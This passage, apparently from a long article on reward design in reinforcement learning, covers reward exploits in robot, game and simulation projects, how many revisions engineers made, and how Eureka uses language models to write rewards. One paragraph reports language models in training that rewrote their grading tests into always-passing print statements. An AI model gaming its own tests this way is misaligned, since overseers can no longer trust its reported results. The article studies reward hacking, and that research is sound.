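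Cassie went through at least five rounds, counting the failed fine-tuning. Standing still was the only exploit, and it disappeared after one patch. When the pelvis shook, the robot was still doing the task, but the shaking would have worn out the machine. The last two revisions were mostly about style. The researchers stopped when they had the gaits they wanted, and someone with other preferences could have kept revising.

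The method needs a first policy that already does roughly the right thing. It also ties each policy to the previous one, not the original, so small unwanted changes could in principle build up over many rounds.

### Stacking bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. The arm had no earlier policy to imitate. They compared four rewards, each adding to the one before.

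| Reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| 1 when the bricks are stacked | Nothing |
| Also 0.25 for holding the first brick at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, very slowly |
| Also 0.125 for having the fingers close to the first brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also smoothly rising rewards for approaching the first brick and then the stacking position | The whole task |

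The table makes the process look tidier than it was. Popov and colleagues mention three unexpected failures during the design of these rewards, but don't give their order or the exact change that followed each.

In one case, the agent grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The rewards for reaching and grasping did not depend on whether the grip suited stacking.

In another, the agent held the brick and never stacked it. To stack it, the agent had to give up the reward for grasping some time before it received the reward for stacking. With the values in the table, stacking earns more. An agent that held the brick for the entire episode would collect at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5, while one that finished stacking by step 50 would collect about 100 over the remaining steps. But an agent that has never stacked anything has never received the larger reward, and it loses some of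 the smaller one with each failed attempt. The smooth reward in the last row helps because it rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick nears its destination.

In the third failure, the agent exploited the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. This worked because the program measured height at the wrong point on the brick. The designers had reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it, which is true of the brick as a whole but not of every point on it.

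Popov and colleagues then changed where episodes began. When some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper, a few agents learned the whole task from the second reward in the table. When episodes started anywhere along the path of a controller that could already stack, the first reward was enough. All the agents then learned the task within a million steps, compared with just under ten million for the full set of rewards and ordinary starts. None of these three exploits would earn any reward if only stacked bricks were rewarded. However, this method requires an existing controller or a human demonstration, and training the controller may require a shaped reward.

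### Running away with a box

The hide-and-seek agents that ran off behind a wall had an even simpler reward. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, gave each hider 1 for every step on which the whole team was hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps, and no agent received any reward during the first 40%, while the hiders prepared and the seekers could not move.

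Hiders rarely ran off with boxes, even without a penalty for leaving the play area, according to the technology site Packt Hub. Baker and colleagues set the penalty at −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider's reward is 2 higher per step when hidden than when seen, so if the penalty applies at every step outside, running away loses far more reward than it gains.

The penalty applied when agents left the play area but not when objects did, so it did not stop hiders from forcing ramps out. In a simpler version of the game, the researchers also penalised agents for taking objects outside, but they do not present this as a response to the missing ramps.

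The researchers did not fix the flaw that let seekers ride on boxes. The paper lists this "box surfing" among the six strategies that emerged from competition, and later among the unwanted behaviours that exploited the environment. It appeared after about 380 million episodes. The researchers had expected no new strategies once the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, which happened after about 110 million episodes. An engineer who inspected the agents then would have seen no sign of the flaw.

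The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, which countered the exploit without anyone changing the reward. Competition can do this only when the exploit harms an opponent who can stop it, and the seekers could not stop a hider who ran away for ever.

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which hiders had to protect food. To keep the hiders near the food, they penalised them for being close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and box them in. The reward was for keeping food from the seekers, and this strategy did that very efficiently. It would be an exploit only if the researchers had wanted the fort for its own sake.

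### Hopping, drifting and twisting

Papers on legged robots seldom list the rewards their authors rejected. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) suggests that the field's successes may have taken a good deal of undocumented trial and error. A few recent papers do record what went wrong.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Lenovo's six-legged robot, Saturn Lite. They began with much the same reward that researchers use for four-legged robots, which tend to learn to trot with it. Saturn Lite instead learned to hop, with all six feet leaving the ground together. They wanted it to alternate between two groups of three legs, which is more stable, so they added a reward of 1 whenever exactly one group was on the ground.

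A robot could also earn this by hopping on the same three legs for ever. Hu and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on how unequally the robot used the two groups:

$$\text{imbalance} = |n_1 - n_2|$$

Here n₁ and n₂ count the foot contacts of each group over a recent period. Over ten steps, a robot that stays on one group has an imbalance of 30, and one that divides its time equally has an imbalance of 0. Hu and colleagues do not say whether they saw the three-legged hop in training or foresaw it. With both terms, the robot walked as they intended. Two-legged robots can hop too. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) adds a penalty for having both feet in the air, because policies may repeatedly leave the ground early in training.

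*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes several faults in the training of a simulated humanoid. The evidence comes from a single training history on one laptop, but the paper is unusually specific about what failed.

The humanoid crept forward whenever it received a command to stand still. Its reward for keeping to the commanded speed was a common bell-shaped formula, which for a command of zero gives

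$$r = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$$

where v is the robot's speed and σ was 0.5. The curve is almost flat at the top. At 0.2 metres per second the robot still received 0.85 of the full reward, and at 0.02 it lost less than 0.002. If drifting brings any small benefit that grows in proportion to speed, such as easier balance, that benefit outweighs the loss near zero. Bora added a cost of 1.5|v| whenever the command was zero. This cost grows in proportion to speed from the start, so at 0.02 metres per second it is already 0.03. The drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

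The original settings came from a robot that turns at the hips, so a penalty for turning the waist seemed unnecessary, and Bora removed it. On rough ground, the new policy twisted the waist to its 45° limit and kept it there on every step. No part of the reward opposed the twist, so even a slight advantage from twisting could push the joint to its limit.

An engineer who compared the return with the task metric would have missed the twist, because the twisted policy had a higher reward than the later, corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). Bora solved this by giving the robot a target waist angle, which was zero half the time, and a reward for matching it. In a later test, the robot held its waist between 28° and 36° when commanded to hold it at 34°.

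### When the reward was not the problem

Bora also tried to teach the humanoid to lift one leg by following a hand-made reference motion, but it kept both feet on the ground. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions or the exploration each improved the quantity they targeted, but none got the robot to stand on one leg.

The robot could not copy the reference motion without falling, because in the lifted pose its centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot. Falling carried a large penalty, so the best available policy was a similar-looking motion with both feet down. Bora found that each degree of lean in the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 9.5 mm, and that a 20° lean brought it to within 2 cm of the foot.

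Even then, a policy that had to learn to lean from the reward leaned only 1–3°. Bora therefore sent the corrected motion directly to the joints and let the policy adjust it. Without any adjustments, the foot stayed off the ground for the whole motion. Checking the robot's balance in one pose would have made the seven attempts unnecessary.

The training statistics had hidden the failure. A program was set to make the motion more demanding whenever the average error was below 0.25 radians, and it did so at every opportunity. The average was only 0.06–0.07 radians because it covered ten joints and the entire motion, but the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (about 1 radian). According to another statistic, the foot reached 61–69% of its target height, but without random exploration noise the policy did not lift the foot at all. The noise had tipped the foot onto its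 toe, which raised its centre, much as flipping the brick had raised the point that Popov and colleagues measured.

Sripada and Warrier (2025) had a similar experience in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* with a small robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. The robot was meant to walk and to roll like a wheel. In simulation, a reward for forward progress and staying upright produced a walk. For rolling, they added a reward for spinning, but the robot made twisting, frog-like hops when the progress reward dominated and rocked in place when the spinning reward did.

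The rocking exploited the spinning reward, while the hop was a legitimate way of making progress without rolling. Sripada and Warrier tuned the reward extensively, but no balance between the two terms produced a proper roll. They then locked the outer hip joints at 90°, so the legs formed the spokes of a wheel, and the robot rolled at about 0.51 metres per second. They already knew from their own equations that this shape would work. The restriction also removed most of the other ways of moving, which an engineer might have wanted to keep.

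Saturn Lite's fault was in the simulator. When Hu and colleagues first put a trained policy on the physical robot, the robot could walk only backwards, and it fell so often going forwards that they needed a tether. They used recordings of the backward walking to train a model of the real motors, put that model into the simulator and trained the policy again. The robot then walked steadily, but only on flat ground.

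Further measurements showed unusually high static friction, the resistance a joint has to overcome before it starts to move. The team had been randomly varying other physical properties during training, a standard way to prepare a policy for a robot whose properties are not known exactly, but had left this one out. Once they included it, the robot could also manage stairs. No exploit prompted any of these revisions. Penalising the falls more heavily would not have addressed their cause.

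### Heat, noise and worn feet

Hardware tests also reveal problems that the task metric leaves out. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that a robot that learned by trial and error on real hardware gradually wore holes in its feet. The project's early simulation experiments produced a highly rewarded behaviour that relied on inaccuracies in the simulator, so the physical robot could not reproduce it.

Once designers know about such problems, they can add rewards to address them. *Olaf* (2025) describes a walking robot version of the snowman from the film *Frozen*. A reward for gentler footsteps lowered its average sound level by 13.5 decibels over a five-minute run, roughly a twentyfold reduction in sound power, and largely preserved its gait. Another reward kept its motors from overheating. In *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), a humanoid trained without a reward for foot height or a penalty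 for stumbling took faster steps, with spikes of force that could have damaged it.

*Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) includes penalties related to heat and battery voltage, and a limit on the torque in each limb to protect the cables. A filter cuts off joint commands that exceed a safe range. The designers penalise the policy for whatever the filter cuts off because the policy might otherwise come to depend on the filter.

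Each of these terms needs a weight, and humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms. The right weights can depend on the learning algorithm, as they did in Hungry Thirsty. *FastTD3* (2025) gives an example with Unitree's G1 humanoid. A reward tuned for the algorithm PPO produced a natural walk with PPO, but with FastTD3 it produced arm movements too abrupt for use on hardware. The researchers strengthened the penalties until FastTD3 produced a smooth gait. When they trained PPO on the revised reward, the robot walked too slowly to be usable.

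A reward with fewer terms may avoid some of this. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that a compact set of terms was enough for robust walking on two humanoids with three algorithms, including FastTD3 and PPO. Some of the terms penalized extreme poses and jerky commands. The researchers also pushed the simulated robots at random during training, so some of the robustness came from the environment.

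Simulated rounds now take very little time and computing power. Sripada and Warrier could train a policy in under 15 minutes on a laptop. A round on hardware still needs a working robot, people to watch it, and often a tether, so engineers make most revisions in the simulator, where wear and heat are easiest to miss. Xie and colleagues reduced the effort by giving Cassie and its simulator the same software interface, so they could move a policy to the robot by copying files. But in their tests, the physical robot's steps were more uneven in length than in the simulator, and the researchers could not determine why.

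## How many rounds it took, and what ended them

The game and robot projects in the previous two sections ranged from no recorded revisions to at least ten. The table counts a change to the reward or the environment as a revision if the record describes the change and a new training run followed. Every count is a lower bound. The number of rounds is one more than the number of revisions, because the first round used the original reward.

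| Project | Revisions documented | Exploits and side effects seen | What ended the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red, Whidden | 3 | Watching water, avoiding Pokémon Centers, buying Magikarp | The agent beat the first gym leader |
| Pokémon Red, four-part reward | 0 | Endless healing | Publication, with the exploit still possible |
| Pokémon Red, whole game | 4 | Gambling, circling trees, fighting the same wild Pokémon | The agent finished the game with the help of scripts |
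| Pokémon Red, loop penalties | 2 | Pacing, pressing one button repeatedly, saving the game | Milder penalties and two fewer buttons |
| Dota 2 | 0 | None reported | Victory over the world champions |
| Gran Turismo | 1 | None reported | Victory over the human team |
| Hide-and-seek | 1 | Running away, forcing ramps out, riding on boxes | Publication, with two exploits still possible |
| Cassie | 4 | Standing still | The researchers had the gaits they wanted |
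| Brick stacking | Unclear | Awkward grip, holding the brick for ever, flipping it | Smoother rewards, or episodes that began partway through the task |
| Saturn Lite | 3 | Hopping | A more accurate simulator |
| Bora's humanoid | 10 | Creeping forward, twisting the waist | Bora sent a corrected motion directly to the joints |
| TARS robot | 2 | Rocking in place | Locked hip joints |

Without brick stacking, the median is two revisions, or three rounds. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), one of the few papers to state the length of the loop explicitly, gives a similar figure. Its robot learned from a reward model trained on human annotations. Early versions of the model gave high rewards to undesired behaviour, and the policies exploited these "delusions". A person then sketched the correct rewards for some of the affected episodes,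 and the researchers retrained both the reward model and the policy. They typically repeated this cycle two or three times per task, until the model's predictions were satisfactory.

### Why the counts are too low

Bora has the highest count in the table and kept an unusually frank record of what failed. OpenAI's designers have a count of zero, but they mention minor adjustments to the Dota 2 reward without describing them. Mudireddy and Patibandla settled on mild penalties "after several iterations" but do not say how many. The counts therefore depend at least as much on how carefully people kept notes as on how often they changed the reward.

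The whole-game Pokémon project shows how rough such counts are. According to *The Environment*, its developers began with fixed-length episodes, tried lengthening them as the agent progressed, and finally let an episode last for a whole game. Those two changes, the rewards for particular maps, and the removal of the script that used the move Cut make four revisions. The developers also adjusted the rewards for healing and cutting trees, but their account doesn't show how often.

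Most papers print only the final reward, and many do not fully specify even the final problem. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely specified its problem in full. They suspect trial and error whenever a paper doesn't explain where its reward came from. Textbooks give engineers little reason to report more. In Sutton and Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook, Knox and colleagues found only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance metric is known.

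Failed projects are also missing from the record, because teams that patch one exploit after another and then give up seldom publish what happened. The median of three rounds comes mostly from projects that produced something worth showing, so a new team can't use it to estimate its chance of finishing in three rounds.

### What stopped the revisions

Engineers often stopped once the agent reached its goal, whether or not exploits remained. GamesRadar calls beating Brock a natural end goal for Whidden's project, but Whidden let the agent play on. Only then could it reach the Magikarp salesman, who stands beyond Brock's gym, and start buying Magikarp. If Whidden had stopped at Brock, nobody would have seen this exploit, even though the reward that caused it was already in place.

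Stopping at the goal is sensible if the remaining exploits do little harm, but that harm can be hard to see. Knox and colleagues point out that some loopholes limit an agent's performance without dominating its behaviour. To find them, an engineer can estimate the return of an episode that contains something undesirable, then estimate it again with the undesirable part removed and as little else changed as possible. If the return falls, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. For instance, removing one full recovery from a battle with a Zubat would reduce the Pokémon agent's healing reward by 2.5, which is more than the 2 it earns for beating a gym leader.

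A few changes removed a whole class of exploits at once. When Whidden rewarded new coordinates instead of new screens, animations such as water could no longer earn exploration reward. OpenAI's designers subtracted the enemy team's rewards in Dota 2, which made every kind of truce worthless. In the brick-stacking task, Popov and colleagues could reward only stacked bricks once episodes began partway through the task, so none of the three unwanted behaviours earned anything. An engineer who makes such a change does not have to list the exploits it covers, but it may cover fewer than the engineer hopes. If the reward for coordinates is too large, for example, the agent explores and avoids battles.

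Other teams restricted the environment or acted on the agent's behalf. The whole-game Pokémon project removed six of its scripts but still used eight at the end. Its developers also started every game with Bulbasaur or Charmander, to guarantee a Pokémon that could learn Cut, and planned the route around Lapras, a gift Pokémon that could learn two other necessary moves. They had listed ways a game could become impossible to win, such as running out of money before finishing in the Safari Zone or having no room in the bag for an essential item. Unlimited money and automatic disposal of items prevent both, so the reward does not have to discourage them. But the agent never learns to manage its money or bag, and its success applies only to the modified game.

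Changing the environment can also fix behavior that looks like an exploit but comes from a fault in the environment. In early versions of Mudireddy and Patibandla's system, the agent spun in place. In Pokémon Red, the first press of a direction button turns the character and the second moves it, but the program sent only one press per action. A penalty for spinning would have punished the agent for trying to walk, so the researchers instead made every movement action send two presses.

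Xie and colleagues found that a policy fine-tuned on a new reward readily loses behavior that the reward leaves out. They therefore tied each new policy for the robot Cassie to its predecessor, which ended the search for a reward that covers everything about walking.

No team in the table writes that it stopped because it ran out of money or patience, though both clearly limited what teams tried. Pleines and colleagues needed five runs of about 72 hours each, including evaluation, to test one changed reward, or 15 days on a single machine. Each training run of the version with memory took 24 days. Booth and colleagues gave their participants an hour, which was enough for 4.1 rewards on average.

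According to *Actually Coding the RL System*, the developers of the whole-game project paid $200 a month for computing until a supporter donated four machines, and they may have put more effort into making the system fast than into getting it to beat the game. Once they had a winning agent, they spent over a month searching for better training settings, which cut a run from a day to seven hours. They would still like to remove many of the rewards that give the agent knowledge of the game, but they say in *Results* that they do not think they can without slowing training.

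### If every patch removed one exploit for good

Patching must eventually succeed if a task has finitely many exploits, training finds one as long as any remain, the engineer always notices it, and each patch removes one for good without creating another. A task that starts with N exploits then needs at most N revisions, or N + 1 rounds if the final clean inspection counts as one.

In practice, the engineer may finish much sooner. An exploit does no harm if it earns less than the intended behaviour and training does not settle on it, so the engineer needs to patch only the more rewarding exploits that the agent can find. This could explain why many projects ended after a few rounds with exploits still possible. But how many exploits matter depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and the length of training, any of which may change later.

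The documented cases show that a patch may not work permanently. The bicycle agent's bonus, described in an earlier section, is harmless at one discount factor but makes circling worthwhile at another. With Mudireddy and Patibandla's penalties, loops still occurred in 4.7% of episodes. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) studied 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. Shihab found that countermeasures reduced the frequency of exploits by at most 54.6% in controlled tests and were harder to use in practice, partly because agents adapt to them. Even if five successive countermeasures each reduced exploits by 54.6%, about 2% of the original exploits would remain.

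Patches also create exploits. Whidden added a reward for levels because the agent ran away from battles, and the agent then began to avoid Pokémon Centers and buy Magikarp. In hide-and-seek, hiders exploited the wall around the arena by forcing ramps through it. Cassie began to exploit its reward by standing still only after its designers had replaced the reward that made its pelvis shake.

The argument can be extended to allow for this. Let each patch remove one exploit and create m new ones on average. Patching the original N exploits creates mN more, patching those creates m²N, and so on. If m is less than 1, the expected number of patches is

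$$N + mN + m^2N + \dots = \frac{N}{1-m}$$

Five exploits then take five patches if m is 0, ten if it is 0.5 and 25 if it is 0.8. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The published cases are too few and too incomplete to estimate m, but they show that it isn't always zero. An engineer can lower m by preferring changes with few side effects, such as potential-based shaping or removing a useless button.

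The engineer must also notice the exploit. Bora's humanoid earned more reward and fell less often with its waist twisted than with the fault corrected, so neither its reward nor its fall rate revealed the problem. In hide-and-seek, the seekers did not start riding on boxes until about 380 million episodes into training, so nobody could have noticed the exploit before then.

### What 30 clean episodes prove

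Engineers usually end the loop after watching the agent for a while and seeing nothing wrong. How much this proves depends on how many episodes they watch. If an agent uses an exploit in a fraction p of its episodes, the chance that n independent episodes contain no exploit is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 episodes, this chance falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

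After 30 episodes with no exploits, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent uses exploits in less than about 10% of episodes. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of exploit-free episodes. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 such episodes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

A smaller sample can easily mislead. Mudireddy and Patibandla's finished agent looped in 4.7% of episodes by their definition, so someone who watched ten episodes would have a 62% chance of seeing no loops, and someone who watched 30 would have a 24% chance.

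These figures assume that the observer recognises every exploit. Shihab built automatic detectors that found 81.7% of exploits, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. If such a detector misses exploits at random, the limit after 30 episodes without an alarm rises from 9.5% to 11.6%. A kind of exploit that the detector cannot recognise could occur in every episode without triggering an alarm.

The 30 episodes also test only one trained policy, and another training run with the same reward may produce a different one. Pleines and colleagues evaluated every run with 30 episodes at each of 25 points during training. In several of their experiments, the agent farmed healing rewards near Pallet Town in at least one of the five runs. If one run in five leads to an exploit, an engineer who trains a single agent has an 80% chance of missing it, however many episodes that agent plays. After five clean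 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the share of bad runs is below about 45%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 30 clean runs, which at 72 hours each would occupy one machine for 90 days.

Even a large sample shows only how an agent behaves under the conditions tested. The Pokémon agent seldom farmed healing rewards with Squirtle but did so constantly with Bulbasaur. Xie and colleagues also found that results depended on the conditions when they copied a stepping policy for Cassie from only 300 stored samples. In undisturbed simulation, the copies averaged 393 points and the original 395. When they made the pelvis 20% heavier, the copies dropped to 350 and the original only to 378.

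The timing of the inspection matters too. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports on two small language models in reinforcement learning that could rewrite the tests used to grade them. For about the first ten training steps, the models tried to cheat and failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly solved the problems legitimately. They then cheated successfully by replacing the tests with print statements that always passed, and this dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared with both models in five runs with different random seeds. An engineer who inspected the models at step 20 might have concluded that the cheating had stopped by itself.

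### More capable agents

Engineers often train a larger network or train for longer after they finish revising a reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train longer on the final reward than on earlier versions. The final agent may then find an exploit that the earlier agents could not.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how well rewards work as agents become more capable. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined a true reward and one or more flawed stand-ins, nine in all. They trained agents on the stand-ins and measured both rewards. Their main experiment varied the size of the neural networks. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as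 the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the stand-in reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
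| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell with five of the nine stand-in rewards. In four of those cases, it dropped abruptly at a certain network size while the stand-in reward rose. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition.

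One of these shifts occurred with the self-driving cars from an earlier section, which blocked a slip road to keep the average speed high. Small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road instead, which raised the average speed but made the average commute longer because the stopped cars made no progress. An engineer who had tested only small networks would have seen cars merge properly and had no reason to revise the reward.

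The pandemic policy changed less obviously, with larger networks imposing restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also counted the political damage from imposing strict rules when the public could see little sign of disease.

The insulin result depends on whose priorities define the true reward. The stand-in reward measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged the treatment by its expected cost to a patient who wanted the cheapest plan, assuming $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger networks used more extra insulin than that for each visit they prevented. A patient who cared mainly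 about health would have preferred the larger networks' treatment.

Other kinds of capability besides network size also mattered. In Riverraid, one reward put too little weight on smooth movement. Longer training exposed this fault, though larger networks did not. The stand-in and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. Allowing cars to control their acceleration more finely lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the pandemic task. Greater capability could also help when the stand-in and true rewards agreed. With a penalty for shooting in Riverraid, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without shooting.

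An engineer who checks whether a stand-in reward rises and falls with the true one can still miss a bad stand-in. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 episodes for each agent they examined. It was positive in every environment they checked except the merging task with average speed as the reward, and it often remained high even for agents that exploited the stand-in. The correlation covers only the agent's current behaviour, so a different policy could still raise one reward and lower the other.

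They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, usually a small network that behaved acceptably. The detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. One detector scored 88% on the pandemic task but 57% on one of the traffic tasks, while another scored 89% on a traffic task and 45% on the pandemic task. Every detector they list fell below 60% on at least one task. The exact scores are uncertain because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but an engineer would still not know in advance which detector to trust.

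Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed rewards, so five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. They also trained a separate agent for each network size, so the sudden drops are differences between agents rather than a sudden change in one agent's behaviour.

Later work with language models followed the change during training and found that its timing is hard to predict. *SimHack* (2026) records the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit the reward. A model that cheats more often before training can take substantially longer to reach this point than one that cheats less. The timing also depends on several parts of the training recipe, which includes the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate. An engineer who changes the recipe can therefore make a model reach this point sooner without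 changing the reward.

### New agents trained on an old reward

A reward can also fail with a new agent that is no more capable than the old one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with rewards learned from comparisons, where a neural network learns to give higher reward to the better of two short clips of behaviour. An agent trains on the current reward and supplies new clips, and the reward and the agent improve together. Researchers usually judge the learned reward by how well this first agent performs.

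McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward and used the same algorithm to train new agents on it from scratch. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated body has to run forward without wasting effort. A program compared the clips according to the true reward, with some random errors. Each reward was learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the first agent trained for between one million and eight million steps. For each length of training, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 new agents per length.

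The longer the first agent trained, the better it ran, but the worse the new agents did. McKinney and colleagues think the clips explain this. After eight million steps, most of the clips showed good running, while the clips from the one-million-step runs also covered poor and middling behaviour. The reward learned from mostly good clips had little information about how to get from flailing to running. The first agent no longer needed that information, but new agents did because they start by flailing.

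A smaller experiment shows why watching the first agent is not enough to judge a learned reward. In a 20 by 20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent should stay inside. The first agents did, and the clips contained little about the outside half, so a single reward network sometimes gave squares there a high reward by accident. Some of the new agents did better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, these accidental rewards shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. The first agents had performed about equally well with one network or five, so their behaviour did not reveal the difference.

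Inspecting the reward network may also miss such faults. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) presents methods for inspecting learned rewards but warns that they can create "a false sense of security" because they do not find every problem.

McKinney and colleagues used simple true rewards, and in another small grid the new agents did not get worse when the first agent trained for longer. It is also unclear whether the same mechanism explains failures in harder tasks. Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018 that new agents failed on frozen rewards in Atari games, but discussed this in only half a page. McKinney and colleagues want researchers to retrain new agents routinely when they evaluate a learned reward. The same check would work for a reward written by hand. It would take one full training run per agent, which is under 15 minutes for the TARS robot and about 36 hours for the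 four-part Pokémon reward.

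## How language models run the loop

Most engineers don't have the patience to retrain several agents for every version of a reward. A computer can do this unattended if it can also generate the next version, and since 2023 researchers have used language models for that step. The model writes a reward as a short program, a script trains an agent on it, and the model receives the results as text.

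### Eureka, step by step

Many later systems build on Eureka, which Ma and colleagues tested with the language model GPT-4. A person gives Eureka a task description, the source code of a simulated environment and a task metric that can score any trained policy. For a simulated humanoid, the description is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" and the metric is the distance the humanoid gains at each step.

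A script cuts the environment's code down to the part that computes the agent's observations, so the language model can see which variables are available. The model then independently writes 16 candidate reward functions, each of which must return the total reward and the value of every component. Some candidates crash, but in every task at least one of the first 16 ran.

Eureka trains one policy on each working candidate with the algorithm PPO and keeps the candidate that scores highest on the task metric. The prompt to the language model then includes figures showing how the metric and each component of the winning reward changed during training, along with advice on reading them. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes, the agent is not learning to affect it, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is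 far larger than the others, the model should shrink it.

The model then writes 16 revisions of the winning reward function, and a new round begins. The prompt contains only the latest winner and its statistics, so the model has no access to earlier rounds. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, with five rounds each time, producing up to 400 candidates per task.

Eureka does not train on the task metric, which can be a poor guide for learning, as it was in the grid with food and water. *Hyperagents* (2026) gives another example with a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot that should raise its torso as high as possible. With torso height as the reward, the robot always stands as tall as it can. It could get higher by jumping, but it would have to crouch first, which lowers the reward.

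One of Eureka's published revisions concerns a robot hand that should turn an object to a target orientation. The first version included a reward equal to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it paid the hand for keeping away. A revision replaced this with a reward that grows as the fingertip approaches. It also introduced a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} & \text{if } \omega > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

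Here ω is the object's speed of rotation, and the program subtracts 0.2 times the penalty from the reward. This reduces the reward by 0.2 when the object turns slightly faster than 0.5, but by only about 0.001 when it turns at 1.5, so the penalty almost vanishes at the speeds it should discourage. Eureka ranks programs by the scores of the policies they train, so a component with faulty logic can remain as long as the score stays high.

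### What the 83% and the 52% measure

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks, such as walking and opening a cabinet, came with the simulator Isaac Gym. The other 20 required two robot hands to do things like throw and catch an object or open a pair of scissors. They compared Eureka's rewards with each task's reference reward, which the task's designers had written by hand. For every final reward, they trained five policies, took each policy's best score across ten checkpoints, and averaged the five scores.

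According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or beat them on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure includes ties.

The average gain of 52% comes from a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

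"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric. A score of 0 means that Eureka's reward did no better than the metric, and 1 means that it did as well as the human reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks had extreme values.

The limits make a large difference. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of score without limits to evaluate a later system. On the cabinet task, the human reward scored 0.123 and the system's reward scored 1.0, a normalised score of 8.1. The system's average was 2.49 over all six tasks and 1.36 without the cabinet task.

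Each side had an advantage in the comparison between Eureka's rewards and human ones. The benchmarks' designers had tuned PPO's settings to work well with the human rewards, which disadvantaged Eureka. But Eureka could test up to 400 candidates against the same metric that later decided the comparison, and nobody recorded how many versions the human designers had tried. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward on several of the two-handed tasks, the resulting reward beat both the human one and the one Eureka had written from scratch. They suggest that people are good at picking relevant variables but less good at combining them into a reward.

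They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the statistics on each reward component, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Writing 32 candidates at once gave worse results than two rounds of 16. Performance dropped with the weaker model GPT-3.5, but it still matched or exceeded performance with the human rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

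### One round on a button

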